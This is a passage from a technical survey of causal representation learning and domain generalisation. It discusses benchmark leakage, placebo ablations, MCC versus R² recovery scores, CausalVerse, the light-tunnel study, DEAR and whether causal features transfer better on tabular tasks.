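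Yu and colleagues compared training the whole network with training only the final layer, which leaves the features learned from ImageNet unchanged. If a classifier's success in the test domain came mainly from what it learned in the training domains, training the whole network should work better. On Office-Home, however, training only the final layer scored 67.9%, against 65.5% for the whole network. On PACS, which contains several styles of picture, the two approaches scored almost the same on photographs (97.7% and 97.4%). On sketches, which look least like ImageNet, training only the final layer scored 45.9% and training the whole network 77.1%. So a method could appear to generalise well because it preserves what the network learned from ImageNet.

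When the network started from self-supervised weights, which are learned from unlabeled pictures, training the whole network was again better on Office-Home than training a single layer (57.3% vs. 43.4%). Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of less leakage. But the gap might also arise because self-supervised features are harder for a single layer to use.

They then ranked ten algorithms using self-supervised weights and, where a dataset had enough domains, two test domains per model. Fishr, which trains for features that are invariant across domains, had led ERM by 70.2% to 69.6% on the old leaderboard. In the new rankings, it fell slightly behind ERM with one type of network (65.4% to 65.7%) and tied with it on another. SWAD came first on every leaderboard, 2.0 to 3.3 points ahead of ERM. It is designed to find flat minima, which are solutions whose error hardly changes when the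 weights change slightly. The most dependable gain therefore came from a method with no causal assumption. The reason for Fishr's fall is less clear, because the new protocol also changed the tuning budget, and the old scores for Fishr and SWAD came from their own papers.

Choosing a model with test data gives less of an advantage when the model is tested on several domains, because the same settings must suit every domain. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues trained on three domains of NICO++, a set of photographs grouped by context, and tested on three others. Choosing settings by test accuracy added 1.26 points when they chose separately for each test domain, and 0.72 points when they used the same settings for all three.

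### When the validation data share the bias

Model selection is harder still when the validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested five methods for correcting image classifiers under this condition, with little data and a very strong correlation. They applied every method to an already trained, biased classifier, so differences in initial training did not affect the comparison.

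Methods that use explanations of the classifier's decisions generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which expands the training data with images edited just enough to change the classifier's answer. Bender led both this comparison and the 2023 paper that proposed the method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

The other four methods need group labels, which record each image's class and whether it contains the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool, which worked poorly when features were complex or groups very unequal. They also found that validation sets contained too few images from the rare groups for reliable tuning. For example, if a validation set has only ten images of coyotes on grass and a classifier gets about 70%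 of such images right, its measured accuracy on that group has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so differences between settings could easily be due to chance. Delzer and Bender note that earlier papers often used validation sets with many examples from rare groups, which made their methods look more practical than they were.

### Breaking the causal assumption on purpose

Even with a well-matched baseline, a causal penalty could help for reasons unrelated to causality. For example, many penalties reduce overfitting. A placebo test checks for this by keeping the penalty, network and tuning budget but breaking the assumption that is supposed to make the method causal. If the gain remains, it did not come from that assumption.

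For a method that uses site labels, researchers can shuffle the labels among the images. Such methods often separate the factors using how their distribution p(z | u) varies with an auxiliary variable u, here the site. Shuffling makes u unrelated to the image, so p(z | u) = p(z) for every site. This removes the variation the method uses, but the penalty still affects training. Similarly, for a method that learns from images before and after an intervention, researchers can pair the images at random.

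The shuffle has to move individual images between sites, because swapping the names of two sites leaves the same images grouped together. If sites have different mixes of species, it is better to shuffle labels only among images of the same species, so that each false site keeps the species mix of the real one. Researchers should also tune the placebo separately and include a run without the penalty, because wrong labels can hurt performance, and a method could beat its placebo yet do no better than training without the penalty.

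Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on CausalVerse, their simulated benchmark with known factors. The images show people in four indoor scenes, and the method, called Sufficient Change, uses scene labels to separate content from variation that depends on the scene. They measured recovery with R², the share of the variance in the true factors that a regression can predict from the representation:

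R² = 1 − Var(z − f(ẑ))/Var(z),

where z holds the true factors, ẑ the learned ones, and f is the regression. With wrong scene labels, R² was −6.77. It averaged about 0.28 across the other two conditions, which used either all four scenes with correct labels or a single scene. A supervised model that learned directly from the true factors remained stable throughout, so the images themselves were not the problem.

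This is good evidence that recovery depends on correct labels, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. A representation with no information about the factors should give an R² of about zero, so a value of −6.77 suggests that the regression failed on new data. Chen and colleagues describe the harm from using a single scene as slight, but MBZUAI's *Causality meets reality*, an article from the university where several of them work, lists it alongside wrong labels as a cause of sharp decline. Chen and colleagues also ran the reverse test on another scene, and recovery clearly improved when they supplied enough different views to satisfy the method's assumption.

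The ablation measures factor recovery, not task accuracy. A classifier trained on the wrong-label representation might still do well, since different representations can support the same predictions. To test whether the causal assumption produced a downstream gain, researchers would have to repeat the ablation and measure accuracy on the downstream task.

Another limitation of shuffling is that it removes all the information in the labels, including information unrelated to causal structure. In *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity*, Yamada, Morioka and Kawahara (2026) trained an encoder on weather records labeled by month, part of the month and time of day. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor to forecast relative humidity three hours ahead. Their method, iCReN, had the lowest error of six methods in five of eight regions.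 A β-VAE, a standard method that ignores the labels, did better than iCReN in two regions. Yamada and colleagues state that they evaluated predictive usefulness rather than recovery of the true factors, because those factors are unknown for the real data.

Where iCReN did better than the β-VAE, the gain may have come from its causal structure or from training the encoder to recognise the season and the hour, since humidity varies with both. Shuffling the time labels would remove both possible sources, so a more informative control would be an encoder trained to predict the same labels without any causal structure. LEAP, another causal method that uses the labels, did worse than the β-VAE in seven regions, so access to labels does not guarantee a gain.

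### Crossing objectives with constraints

A new causal method may also include a new training objective, such as contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to pick out the matching item from a set of candidates. In May 2026, Li and colleagues tested how much the objective matters by changing it while keeping the causal constraint fixed. They used CausalVerse and measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

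The MCC ranged from 0.08 to 0.36 across six objectives on videos of a robot, and from 0.38 to 0.62 on images of a ball on a slope. Contrastive learning scored highest on both, while ordinary reconstruction, in which a decoder rebuilds the encoder's input, scored 0.25 and 0.48 respectively. If researchers had introduced the contrastive objective and the causal constraint together, they could easily have credited the constraint with an improvement that came from the objective.

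The best objective may also depend on the constraint. Masked reconstruction, in which the model sees part of an image and reconstructs the whole, scored lower than ordinary reconstruction with the original image constraint (0.38 versus 0.48). It scored slightly higher (0.43 versus 0.40) with a constraint that encourages each coordinate to affect few of the decoder's outputs. Li and colleagues don't report how these scores vary between seeds, so the 0.03 difference may be noise.

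All of these runs included a constraint, so they do not show how much the constraint contributed. Measuring that would require also running each objective without it. For example, if contrastive learning reached an MCC of 0.60 on the ball images without the constraint, the constraint would account for only 0.02 of the 0.62. As in the label ablation, these scores measure recovery, not accuracy on a downstream task.

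### A worked ablation

The research group with the new camera-trap classifier could break down its gain as follows. All the numbers are invented. Each line keeps the changes from the lines above it, except that line 7 replaces the shuffled labels with the true ones.

| Line | Change | Accuracy at unseen sites | Difference from previous line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older classifier, trained with ERM | 60.0% | |
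| 2 | New method's network and pretrained weights | 64.5% | +4.5 |
| 3 | New method's augmentation | 66.5% | +2.0 |
| 4 | New method's tuning budget | 67.5% | +1.0 |
| 5 | New method's objective, with λ = 0 | 69.0% | +1.5 |
| 6 | Causal penalty with shuffled site labels | 69.4% | +0.4 |
| 7 | Causal penalty with true site labels | 70.2% | +0.8 |
| 8 | Final model chosen on the test sites | 72.5% | +2.3 |

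Lines 1 to 4 all use ERM. The better network, weights, augmentation and tuning account for 7.5 of the 12.5 points, so the older classifier was a weak baseline. Line 5 adds the new objective without the causal penalty and gains another 1.5 points.

In line 6, the penalty is present but the site labels carry no information, so the extra 0.4 points, if real, must come from a general effect of the penalty, such as less overfitting. Only the 0.8 points between lines 6 and 7 depend on the true site labels. Even that gain would not show that the encoder had recovered the coat and the light as separate factors, because true labels could help in other ways.

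The difference may also be due to chance. Suppose each line is the average of ten seeds, and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.2²/10 + 1.2²/10) ≈ 0.54 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8 points, the group would need about 36 seeds per line. The group would need more test sites, rather than more seeds, to show whether the result holds at other sites.

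Line 8 adds 2.3 points by using the test sites to choose the final model. The group should leave this line out of the comparison, or choose the baseline's final model the same way.

The order of the lines can also affect how much each change seems to help. If augmentation and the causal penalty both make the classifier rely less on the background, whichever is added first will seem to help more. The group could check this by repeating lines 6 and 7 without augmentation. If the difference between them grew from 0.8 to 4 points, that would suggest the true site labels help, but that augmentation can provide most of the same benefit without them.

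## When the true factors are known, do recovery and task performance go together?

When researchers generate images themselves, they know the true factors behind each one, so they can measure both how well a representation recovers those factors and how well it serves a downstream task. Such studies have found only a loose connection between the two. A representation can contain nearly all the information about the factors, which is enough for many tasks, while mixing them together in its coordinates. A representation that separates the factors can still fail on unfamiliar images.

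### Two measures of recovery

Researchers usually measure recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) or R². In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 relied on MCC and 9 on R². Newer work such as *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses both.

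For true factors z₁, …, z_d and learned coordinates ẑ₁, …, ẑ_d,

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|.

Here π pairs each factor with its own coordinate. The MCC is 1 if every coordinate is a rescaled copy of a different factor. Most researchers use the Pearson correlation, which measures how close a relation is to a straight line. A coordinate that equals the cube of a Gaussian factor counts as recovering that factor under most definitions of identifiability, but their Pearson correlation is only 0.77. Their Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, is 1.

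The regression used to compute R² usually takes all the coordinates as input, so it can undo a blend. This is why encoder A, which separates the coat from the light, and encoder B, which blends them, both have an R² of 1. B's MCC, however, is only 0.71. A downstream predictor also uses all the coordinates, so R² is more like a task score than MCC is.

### What correlated factors do to the scores

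Encoders A and B were easy to compare because the two factors were independent. In a causal model, factors are often correlated because some influence others. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, derive how this affects R². Suppose darker animals tend to come out in dimmer light, so that the dimness of the light, D, influences the darkness of the coat in the photograph, C:

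C := aD + e,

where e is noise with mean zero, independent of D. Let one coordinate be ẑ = h(D), where h is invertible. This coordinate measures the light and nothing else. The best prediction of C from it is aD, so

R²(C, ẑ) = Var(aD)/Var(C) = a²Var(D)/(a²Var(D) + Var(e)).

If both factors have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, then a = 0.9, Var(e) = 0.19 and R² = 0.81. Someone who saw only that score could easily conclude that the coordinate had captured the coat. The score would approach 1 with less noise and 0 with more, even though the encoder would be the same.

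Yao and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with several causally related variables. They trained a representation to measure one hidden factor. It predicted that factor with an R² of 0.998, but it also predicted two others with R² values of 0.75 and 0.80. They propose an alternative score, T-MEX, based on testing whether a coordinate still depends on a factor once the other factors are known.

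Correlation can also make a blend look like a clean recovery to MCC. Suppose an encoder outputs the sum D + C in both of its coordinates. If the factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, then

corr(D, D + C) = (1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2).

At ρ = 0.9, this correlation and the correlation with C are both about 0.975. The MCC is therefore also about 0.975, even though the encoder has merged two factors into one number and they can't be separated again.

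Yao and colleagues make the stronger claim that MCC "would obtain the highest value 1" for a representation that recovers one factor perfectly and blends two others with any nonzero weights. This is not quite right. By the formula, which Joshi and colleagues also derive, equal weights and a correlation of 0.9 give an MCC over the three factors of (1 + 0.975 + 0.975)/3 = 0.983. MCC reaches 1 only in the limit, as the two blended factors become perfectly correlated. The practical warning still holds, because few readers would take 0.983 as a sign of failure.

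The next table compares four representations of D and C, with R² computed from both coordinates together.

| Learned coordinates | MCC, ρ = 0 | MCC, ρ = 0.9 | R², ρ = 0 | R², ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D + 0.5C and 0.5D + C | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| D + C and D − C | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| D + C and D + C | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Joshi and colleagues state that the MCC of a blended representation approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1. This is true of most blends, but the third row is an exception because the difference D − C cancels what the two factors share. As the factors become more correlated, D − C becomes less correlated with either, and the MCC falls towards 0.5. Correlation between factors can therefore raise or lower the MCC, so it is unsafe to compare MCCs from datasets whose factors are correlated to different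 degrees.

Joshi and colleagues recommend R² when factors are correlated. This does not contradict the criticism by Yao and colleagues, because the two groups use R² for different purposes. Joshi and colleagues predict the factors from the whole representation to test whether it contains them in some linear mixture. Yao and colleagues test whether a single coordinate measures only one factor. Even the first use has a weakness, as the last row shows. The encoder that merged the two factors still has an R² of 0.95, because each factor predicts the other well.

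One remedy is to score the representation on data in which the factors vary independently. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes a procedure that chooses the best coordinate for each concept on one dataset, then computes the correlations on a test set where the concepts are unrelated. This procedure would lower the merged encoder's MCC from 0.975 to 0.71. It works only if someone can produce such data, and the encoder may have to process combinations of factors that were rare in training.

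Small samples cause a separate problem. MCC uses the best matches among many correlations, so some coordinates will match factors by chance. Joshi and colleagues estimate that a representation with no information about the factors, but many more coordinates than factors, will still have an MCC of at least about √((2 ln m)/n), where m is the number of coordinates and n the number of samples. For 64 coordinates and 500 samples, that is 0.13. In their tests, which included very small samples, a random representation with half as many coordinates as samples scored 0.83. They advise reporting a random encoder's score alongside the trained encoder's.

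### Studies from 2019 to 2022

Early studies of recovery and usefulness mostly trained variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. The images typically showed simple objects with known shapes, sizes, colours and positions. Researchers usually called recovery "disentanglement" and measured it with several scores. One of the most common scores measures the extent to which each coordinate of the vector helps predict only one factor. Joshi and colleagues later showed that this score can be perfect even when the representation has lost nine of ten factors.

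In the largest study, published with the impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They then trained simple predictors of the true factors on each representation, using different numbers of labelled examples. They measured sample efficiency as the accuracy with 100 examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000. If separate factors make learning easier, the more disentangled representations should have had higher ratios, but they found no clear sign of this.

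The result may depend on which disentanglement score is used. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that the scores did not always agree on which representations were disentangled. The efficiency ratio can also mislead, as Shen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2022). A predictor that is 50% accurate with either 100 or 10,000 examples has a perfect ratio but is useless. The task matters too, since van Steenkiste and colleagues found in 2019 that disentangled representations did help models learn abstract visual reasoning from fewer examples.

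In 2021, Träuble and colleagues introduced correlations between pairs of factors in the training images and trained 4,260 models. The learned coordinates tended to blend strongly correlated factors, likely because these methods reward independent coordinates, which is the wrong goal when the factors themselves are dependent. Shen and colleagues prove that methods which assume independent factors fail to separate causally related ones, even when they train on labels for the factors. Träuble and colleagues could undo much of the blending with a small number of labels, or by training on pairs of images that differed in only a few factors.

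Blended factors can make a representation harder to use even when accuracy is high. Suppose a conservation group wants a classifier that ignores the light. If one coordinate contains both light and coat, the group can't delete it without losing information about the animal's coat.

Dittadi and colleagues (2021) tested transfer, including from simulated to real images. Their dataset had a million simulated pictures of a robot finger and a cube, and more than 1,800 annotated photographs of the same setup. In some tests, the encoder had seen the full range of images but the predictor had not. For example, the predictor might train on cubes of a few colours and be tested on others. More disentangled representations did better in these tests. When the images were also new to the encoder, as the real photographs were, disentanglement mattered much less, and adding noise to the training images helped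 more.

Two other studies tested new combinations of familiar factors. Montero and colleagues (2021) left certain combinations out of the training images, such as one shape at certain positions, and asked VAEs to reconstruct them. The models reconstructed only the easy cases, however disentangled they were. The same happened when the researchers skipped the encoder and gave the decoder the true factors, so perfect recovery was not enough for this task. Schott and colleagues (2022) trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods, some of them fully supervised, and asked them to infer the factors of images outside the training range, such as images of large objects after training on small and medium-sized ones. Every method struggled, although when only one factor was out of range, the models could still infer the others fairly well.

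These results are consistent if separation mainly helps the predictor that uses the representation. A predictor trained on a few cube colours may be able to ignore colour if colour has its own coordinate. But if an encoder gives wrong values for an unfamiliar image, the arrangement of its coordinates can't help much. Most of the models were small and the pictures simple, so these effects may differ in size for the large pretrained encoders that people use now.

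### CausalVerse

More recent work uses richer images. CausalVerse, the simulated benchmark by Chen and colleagues, contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos in 24 scenes, which show people in rooms, physical processes, robots handling objects, and traffic. For each scene, Chen and colleagues specified a causal graph, sampled its variables and passed them to rendering software, so they know the value of every factor. The number of factors ranges from 3 to more than 100.

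They tested four methods that learn without factor labels on three physical scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light passing through a refracting material. They also trained a supervised network on the true factors, to check that a network of this kind could learn them. The scores are averages over the three scenes.

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on the true factors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
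| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

No unsupervised method averaged above 0.6 in MCC, but three had high R² values, so a regression could predict most of the variation in the factors from their representations. Among the unsupervised methods, contrastive learning had the highest R², while Sufficient Change had the highest MCC. Contrastive learning would probably do very well on a downstream task such as estimating the ball's speed with a flexible predictor, even though its coordinates are further from the true factors than those of Sufficient Change.

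There are several possible reasons for the gap. The contrastive and multiview methods aim to recover groups of factors rather than single ones, so a low MCC doesn't contradict their theory. Sufficient Change does aim to recover single factors, but it needs more distinct views than the four available in these scenes. Some of the gap could also come from curved relations between coordinates and factors, which Pearson correlation penalises. But the distortion would have to be severe to explain an MCC of 0.43, since even the fifth power of a Gaussian factor has a correlation of 0.49 with the factor itself.

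The high R² values may also somewhat overstate how well the encoders captured the factors. In the physical scenes, Chen and colleagues sampled some variables and computed others from physical laws. An encoder that captured only the sampled variables could still score well on the computed ones, much as the merged encoder scored well on both D and C.

On videos, recovery was worse by both measures. Five methods designed for sequences had MCCs between 0.17 and 0.25 and R² values between 0.49 and 0.65 on two scenes. Li and colleagues also found this gap between the two measures when they compared training objectives. On robot videos, contrastive learning had an MCC of 0.36 and an R² of 0.92. Prototype-based learning, which groups similar representations and trains the network to predict the group, had an MCC of 0.16 and an R² of 0.80.

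The main CausalVerse experiments did not include an ordinary downstream task such as classification, so they don't measure usefulness directly. But R² is also a task score, since it measures how well the true factors can be predicted from the representation. A representation can therefore score almost perfectly on the task that seems closest to recovery without separating the factors.

Sadeghi and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, observe that a model may do well at one kind of evaluation, such as reconstructing images, and badly at another, such as discovering the causal graph. They propose an aggregate measure to make models easier to compare. This would help someone choose one model for many purposes, but it would hide a gap like the one between 0.97 and 0.43.

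### A physical system with known factors

Tests on rendered images don't show how the methods would handle images from a real camera. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a light tunnel, a long chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarisers, filters that pass light vibrating in one direction, sit between the lamp and the camera. A computer sets the five causal factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the polariser angles θ₁ and θ₂. The camera and several sensors produce the observations.

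The light that reaches the camera varies roughly with cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), plus a small constant because the polarisers never block all of it. This depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections off the frames form a halo in the image that reveals each angle separately. A small supervised network trained on 5,000 images predicted the inputs with an R² of 0.976 on one dataset and 0.914 on another, so the images contained the information needed to predict them.

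Gamella and colleagues chose the input values according to causal models that matched the assumptions of each method they tested. The causal structure was therefore artificial, and only the step from inputs to measurements was real. To find out whether that step caused any failures, they built a neural network simulator that produced noise-free images from the same inputs, then ran each method on both real and simulated data.

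The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues learns from several sets of images, each with an intervention on a different factor. It received 10,000 images from the unaltered system and 10,000 from each of five interventions. Its MCC was 0.891 on the simulated images and 0.285 on the real ones, where the causal graph it estimated also changed from one training run to the next.

Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the images. The lamp's flicker, at 2,000 times a second, interacts with the camera, and the relative strength of the noise depends on the polariser angles. The method's code assumes that the same factors always give the same image. This explanation is plausible, but a neural network produced the simulated images, so they could differ from the real ones in other ways. A more direct test would be to add realistic noise to the simulator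 and check whether the MCC fell to about 0.3.

The other two methods did about as badly on the simulated data as on the real data. The multiview method takes two kinds of measurement of the same event and should keep the factors that affect both. When Gamella and colleagues paired the camera with sensors of light and electric current, the method recovered the three colours. When they paired the camera with a sensor that reads a polariser's angle almost directly, the image encoder failed to capture the angle. Limited capacity did not cause this failure, because the same image encoder predicted both polariser angles with an R² of 0.993 after supervised training.

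CITRIS learns from sequences labeled with the factor that each intervention changed. It divides its coordinates into groups, one for each factor, and each group should predict only its own factor. On real data, the average R² for a group's own factor was 0.09, while the highest R² for a wrong factor was 0.62. On simulated data, the figures were 0.12 and 0.64. Gamella and colleagues computed these scores on independently sampled inputs, so correlated factors cannot explain the high score for wrong factors.

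The simulated data support blaming the messiness of the real world only for the contrastive method's failure. Without the simulator, it would have been natural to blame it for all three. For the other two methods, Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of violated assumptions and training difficulties, and they can't rule out that a different architecture or more data would help. They did search widely over hyperparameters and reproduce synthetic experiments from the original papers to check their setup. They left out the part of the original CITRIS procedure that uses the true factors to help select the final model, because nobody would have those factors in practice.

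### How far simulated results carry over

A high recovery score in a simulation is weak evidence that a method would recover the factors of real photographs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CausalVerse's causal structures are hand-designed and that its images lack natural noise, such as differences between sensors. The contrastive method's fall from 0.891 to 0.285 shows how much the difference between simulated and real images can matter, even in a system simple enough for a small neural network to imitate. Schott and colleagues also found that performance dropped as images became more realistic.

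It is also hard to generalize confidently from failures. A method may fail in a simulation because the data broke its assumptions, as with the four views given to Sufficient Change, or because the training went badly. Gamella and colleagues argue that a method that fails in the light tunnel can be expected to fail in more complex real settings. This is reasonable for a method presented as widely applicable, but less so for one designed for a narrow type of data.

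The gap between the two measures of recovery is informative even when the images are less realistic. If a representation can have an R² of 0.97 and an MCC of 0.43 in a rendered scene with a few objects, then high predictive accuracy does not guarantee that the factors are separate, and there is no obvious reason why it would with more complicated images. Nobody knows how often this gap occurs on real datasets, because measuring it would require knowing the true factors.

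### Targets built from the factors

Some real datasets record attributes that researchers can treat as factors. CelebA, a large collection of celebrity face photographs, has labels for attributes such as smiling and wearing makeup. Shen and colleagues used it to test DEAR, a method that learns a representation together with a causal model of chosen attributes. They report that DEAR needed fewer labelled examples on a downstream task, and suggest that this was a benefit of disentangled causal representations.

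Shen and colleagues constructed the downstream target from six labels. It is 1 if the person in a photograph is labelled as young, female, wearing makeup, not chubby, and without a receding hairline or bags under the eyes, and 0 otherwise. Before the downstream test, they trained DEAR's encoder on the same six labels and gave it the causal graph they assumed for those labels. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on 100 or 10,000 examples of the target.

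| Classifier | 100 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard image network | 68.1% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on the six labels | 76.8% | 83.8% |
| VAE trained with the six labels | 77.1% | 79.9% |
| DEAR | 84.4% | 85.1% |

The fairest comparison is with the second row, because that network had the same attribute labels. DEAR leads it by 7.6 points with 100 examples but by little more than one point with 10,000. Shen and colleagues also changed the training data so that an open mouth matched the target in 80% of photographs. In the worst of the four combinations of target and mouth, DEAR's accuracy was then about 77%, compared with 59% for networks trained directly on the photographs.

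It is less clear that the causal part of DEAR produced these gains. Shen and colleagues attribute the VAE's weaker results to its assumption that the factors are independent, but DEAR also uses a different training algorithm. Another baseline, a VAE with a causal model, scored only 67.9% with 100 examples, despite having the same six labels and the same graph. With the same number of examples, DEAR still scored 82.8% when it received only a causal ordering of the attributes instead of the graph. So the details of the graph seem to matter less than how the method uses it, or than other parts of the method.

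How the target was built also limits what the result can show. The target can be computed from the six labels without any learning, so a representation with one readable coordinate for each label has an obvious advantage. Good performance is fair evidence that the six attributes are easy to read from the representation. But they are easy to read because the encoder trained on them, so the test reveals little about whether the method could discover unlabelled factors. The sample-efficiency test by Locatello and colleagues also used the factors themselves as targets, though their encoders had not trained on factor labels.

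A camera-trap team could set up the same kind of test by defining a target as "dark coat and dim light" and training an encoder to predict the coat and the light. The encoder would probably do well with few examples. To find out whether separate factors help identify species, the team would have to use species names assigned without reference to those two labels, and compare DEAR with a network trained on the same coat and light labels.

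## Does higher accuracy in a new domain show that causal features were learned?

Researchers value tests in new domains because a causal mechanism, such as the effect of altitude on temperature, should stay fixed when other parts of the system change. But high accuracy in a new domain shows that a method learned causal features only if predictors that use causal features do well there and other predictors do badly. On real benchmarks, the second condition often fails, and the first sometimes does too.

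### Why causal predictors should transfer

The formal argument concerns the worst case. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set it out as follows. Suppose a fixed mechanism produces the target Y from its direct causes plus noise, and the predictor can see all of those causes. Let Q range over every distribution that somebody could create by intervening on the features while leaving Y's own mechanism alone. The parameters of the true mechanism then satisfy

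θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))],

where ℓ is the loss. No other predictor has a lower worst-case error.

For example, let X be a cause of the target and Z an effect of it, as past smoking and high blood pressure are for diabetes in Nastl and Hardt's classification:

X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y, Z := Y + U_Z,

where each noise term has mean 0 and variance 1. Predicting Y from X alone gives a mean squared error of 1. The average (X + Z)/2 does better, with an error of 0.5. But if somebody fixes Z at 10, that predictor's error jumps to 26.25, while the error of the predictor that uses only X stays at 1. Since Z could take any value, the first predictor's error has no upper limit.

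Most new domains involve a much milder shift than that. Suppose Z becomes a noisier measurement, so that U_Z has variance v. The error of (X + Z)/2 is then (1 + v)/4, which stays below 1 until the noise variance has tripled. Nastl and Hardt also found in their simulations that causal features gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong. The theorem guarantees that causal features have the best worst-case accuracy, not that they have the best accuracy in the one case a benchmark measures.

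### Invariant risk minimisation

Often nobody knows which features are causal, so a method must find the stable ones from the data. Ordinary training won't do this, since it uses any feature that is informative on average, as *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) explains. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation φ and a classifier w that solve

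minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_w̄ R^e(w̄∘φ) for every training domain e.

R^e is the average loss in domain e. The constraint requires a single classifier to be the best possible one for φ's output in every training domain. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, the practical version adds a penalty that grows when a small change to the classifier would reduce the loss in some domain.

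In the coyote and dog example, suppose the coat indicates the right animal 80% of the time at every site, while the background does so 90% of the time at site A and 70% at site B. Given rocks, the best estimate of the probability of a coyote is 0.9 at A and 0.7 at B, so no classifier based on the background is optimal at both. Given a coyote-like coat, the best estimate is 0.8 at both sites, so a classifier based on the coat satisfies the constraint. The constraint rules out the background only if the loss depends on predicted probabilities, as log loss does. If the loss only counted errors, "rocks mean coyote" would be the best background rule at both sites and would satisfy the constraint.

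The constraint does not exclude the background if it happens to be equally reliable at every training site. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) discusses this failure and notes that enough training domains could expose such features. It proposes penalizing the entropy of the representation given the label, which favours features that vary little among animals of the same species. This helps only if the coat varies less than the background. If the coat is right 80% of the time and the background 90%, their entropies given the label are 0.72 and 0.47 bits, so the penalty would favour the background.

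Unstable cues can also combine into a stable one. Suppose the hour of the day is a second spurious cue, right 70% of the time at site A and 90% at site B, the reverse of the background's accuracies. Let φ record only whether the two cues both indicate a coyote, both indicate a dog, or disagree. If their errors are independent given the species, they are right in 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03) ≈ 95% of the cases where they agree, at both sites. Where they disagree, each animal is equally likely. The combination therefore satisfies the constraint without using any feature of the animal. Its log loss is about 0.36, compared with 0.50 for the coat, so including it would reduce the loss that IRM minimizes. Adding a third training site, where both cues were right 60% of the time, would make the combination unstable.

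IRM can reject a core feature. Suppose coyotes make up half the animals at site A but only a fifth at site C. A coyote-like coat then means an 80% chance of a coyote at A and 50% at C. Species produces the coat in the same way at both sites, but the probability of the species given the coat depends on how common each species is. A strict version of IRM's constraint would therefore exclude the unadjusted coat feature.

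### Sixteen tabular tasks

IRM's failures could be failures of one training objective, so Nastl and Hardt tested the causal features themselves. They used tables of data about people, in which each column already records a meaningful variable. No encoder has to discover the variables, and researchers can use outside knowledge to decide which ones cause the target. The 16 tasks covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt compared all the features with two selections:

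- Causal features almost certainly influence the target, and it is hard to argue that the target influences them.
- Arguably causal features include the causal ones, plus any whose influence is plausible or may run in both directions.

For diabetes, the causal features include education and past smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat, and treatment can change their weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to them.

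Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and specialised methods on each set of features. They gave each method 50 hyperparameter trials and selected models by validation accuracy in the training domains. In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every feature were more accurate than predictors restricted to causal features, both in the training domains and in new ones. Their accuracy also never fell more between domains than that of the restricted predictors, and it usually fell less. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM and similar methods, which typically scored within the range of standard models trained on the two causal selections.

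The size of the gap needs careful interpretation. For length of stay in intensive care, Nastl and Hardt labelled only 5 of 7,491 features as causal, so the causal predictor had far less information. In the sepsis task, the arguably causal set contained 39 of 40 features and was nearly identical to the full set. On diabetes, the out-of-domain accuracies they plot span only about one percentage point. Still, the direction of the gap was the same in every task and did not change when they moved single features between groups.

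The study also uses "causal" narrowly, to mean only features that cause the target. In the camera-trap example, this would exclude even the coat, a core feature, because species causes the coat. The study shows that the most accurate predictor in a new domain often uses many features that do not cause the target. Given the narrow definition, this doesn't show that recovering the factors behind an image is useless.

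### The causal features shifted too

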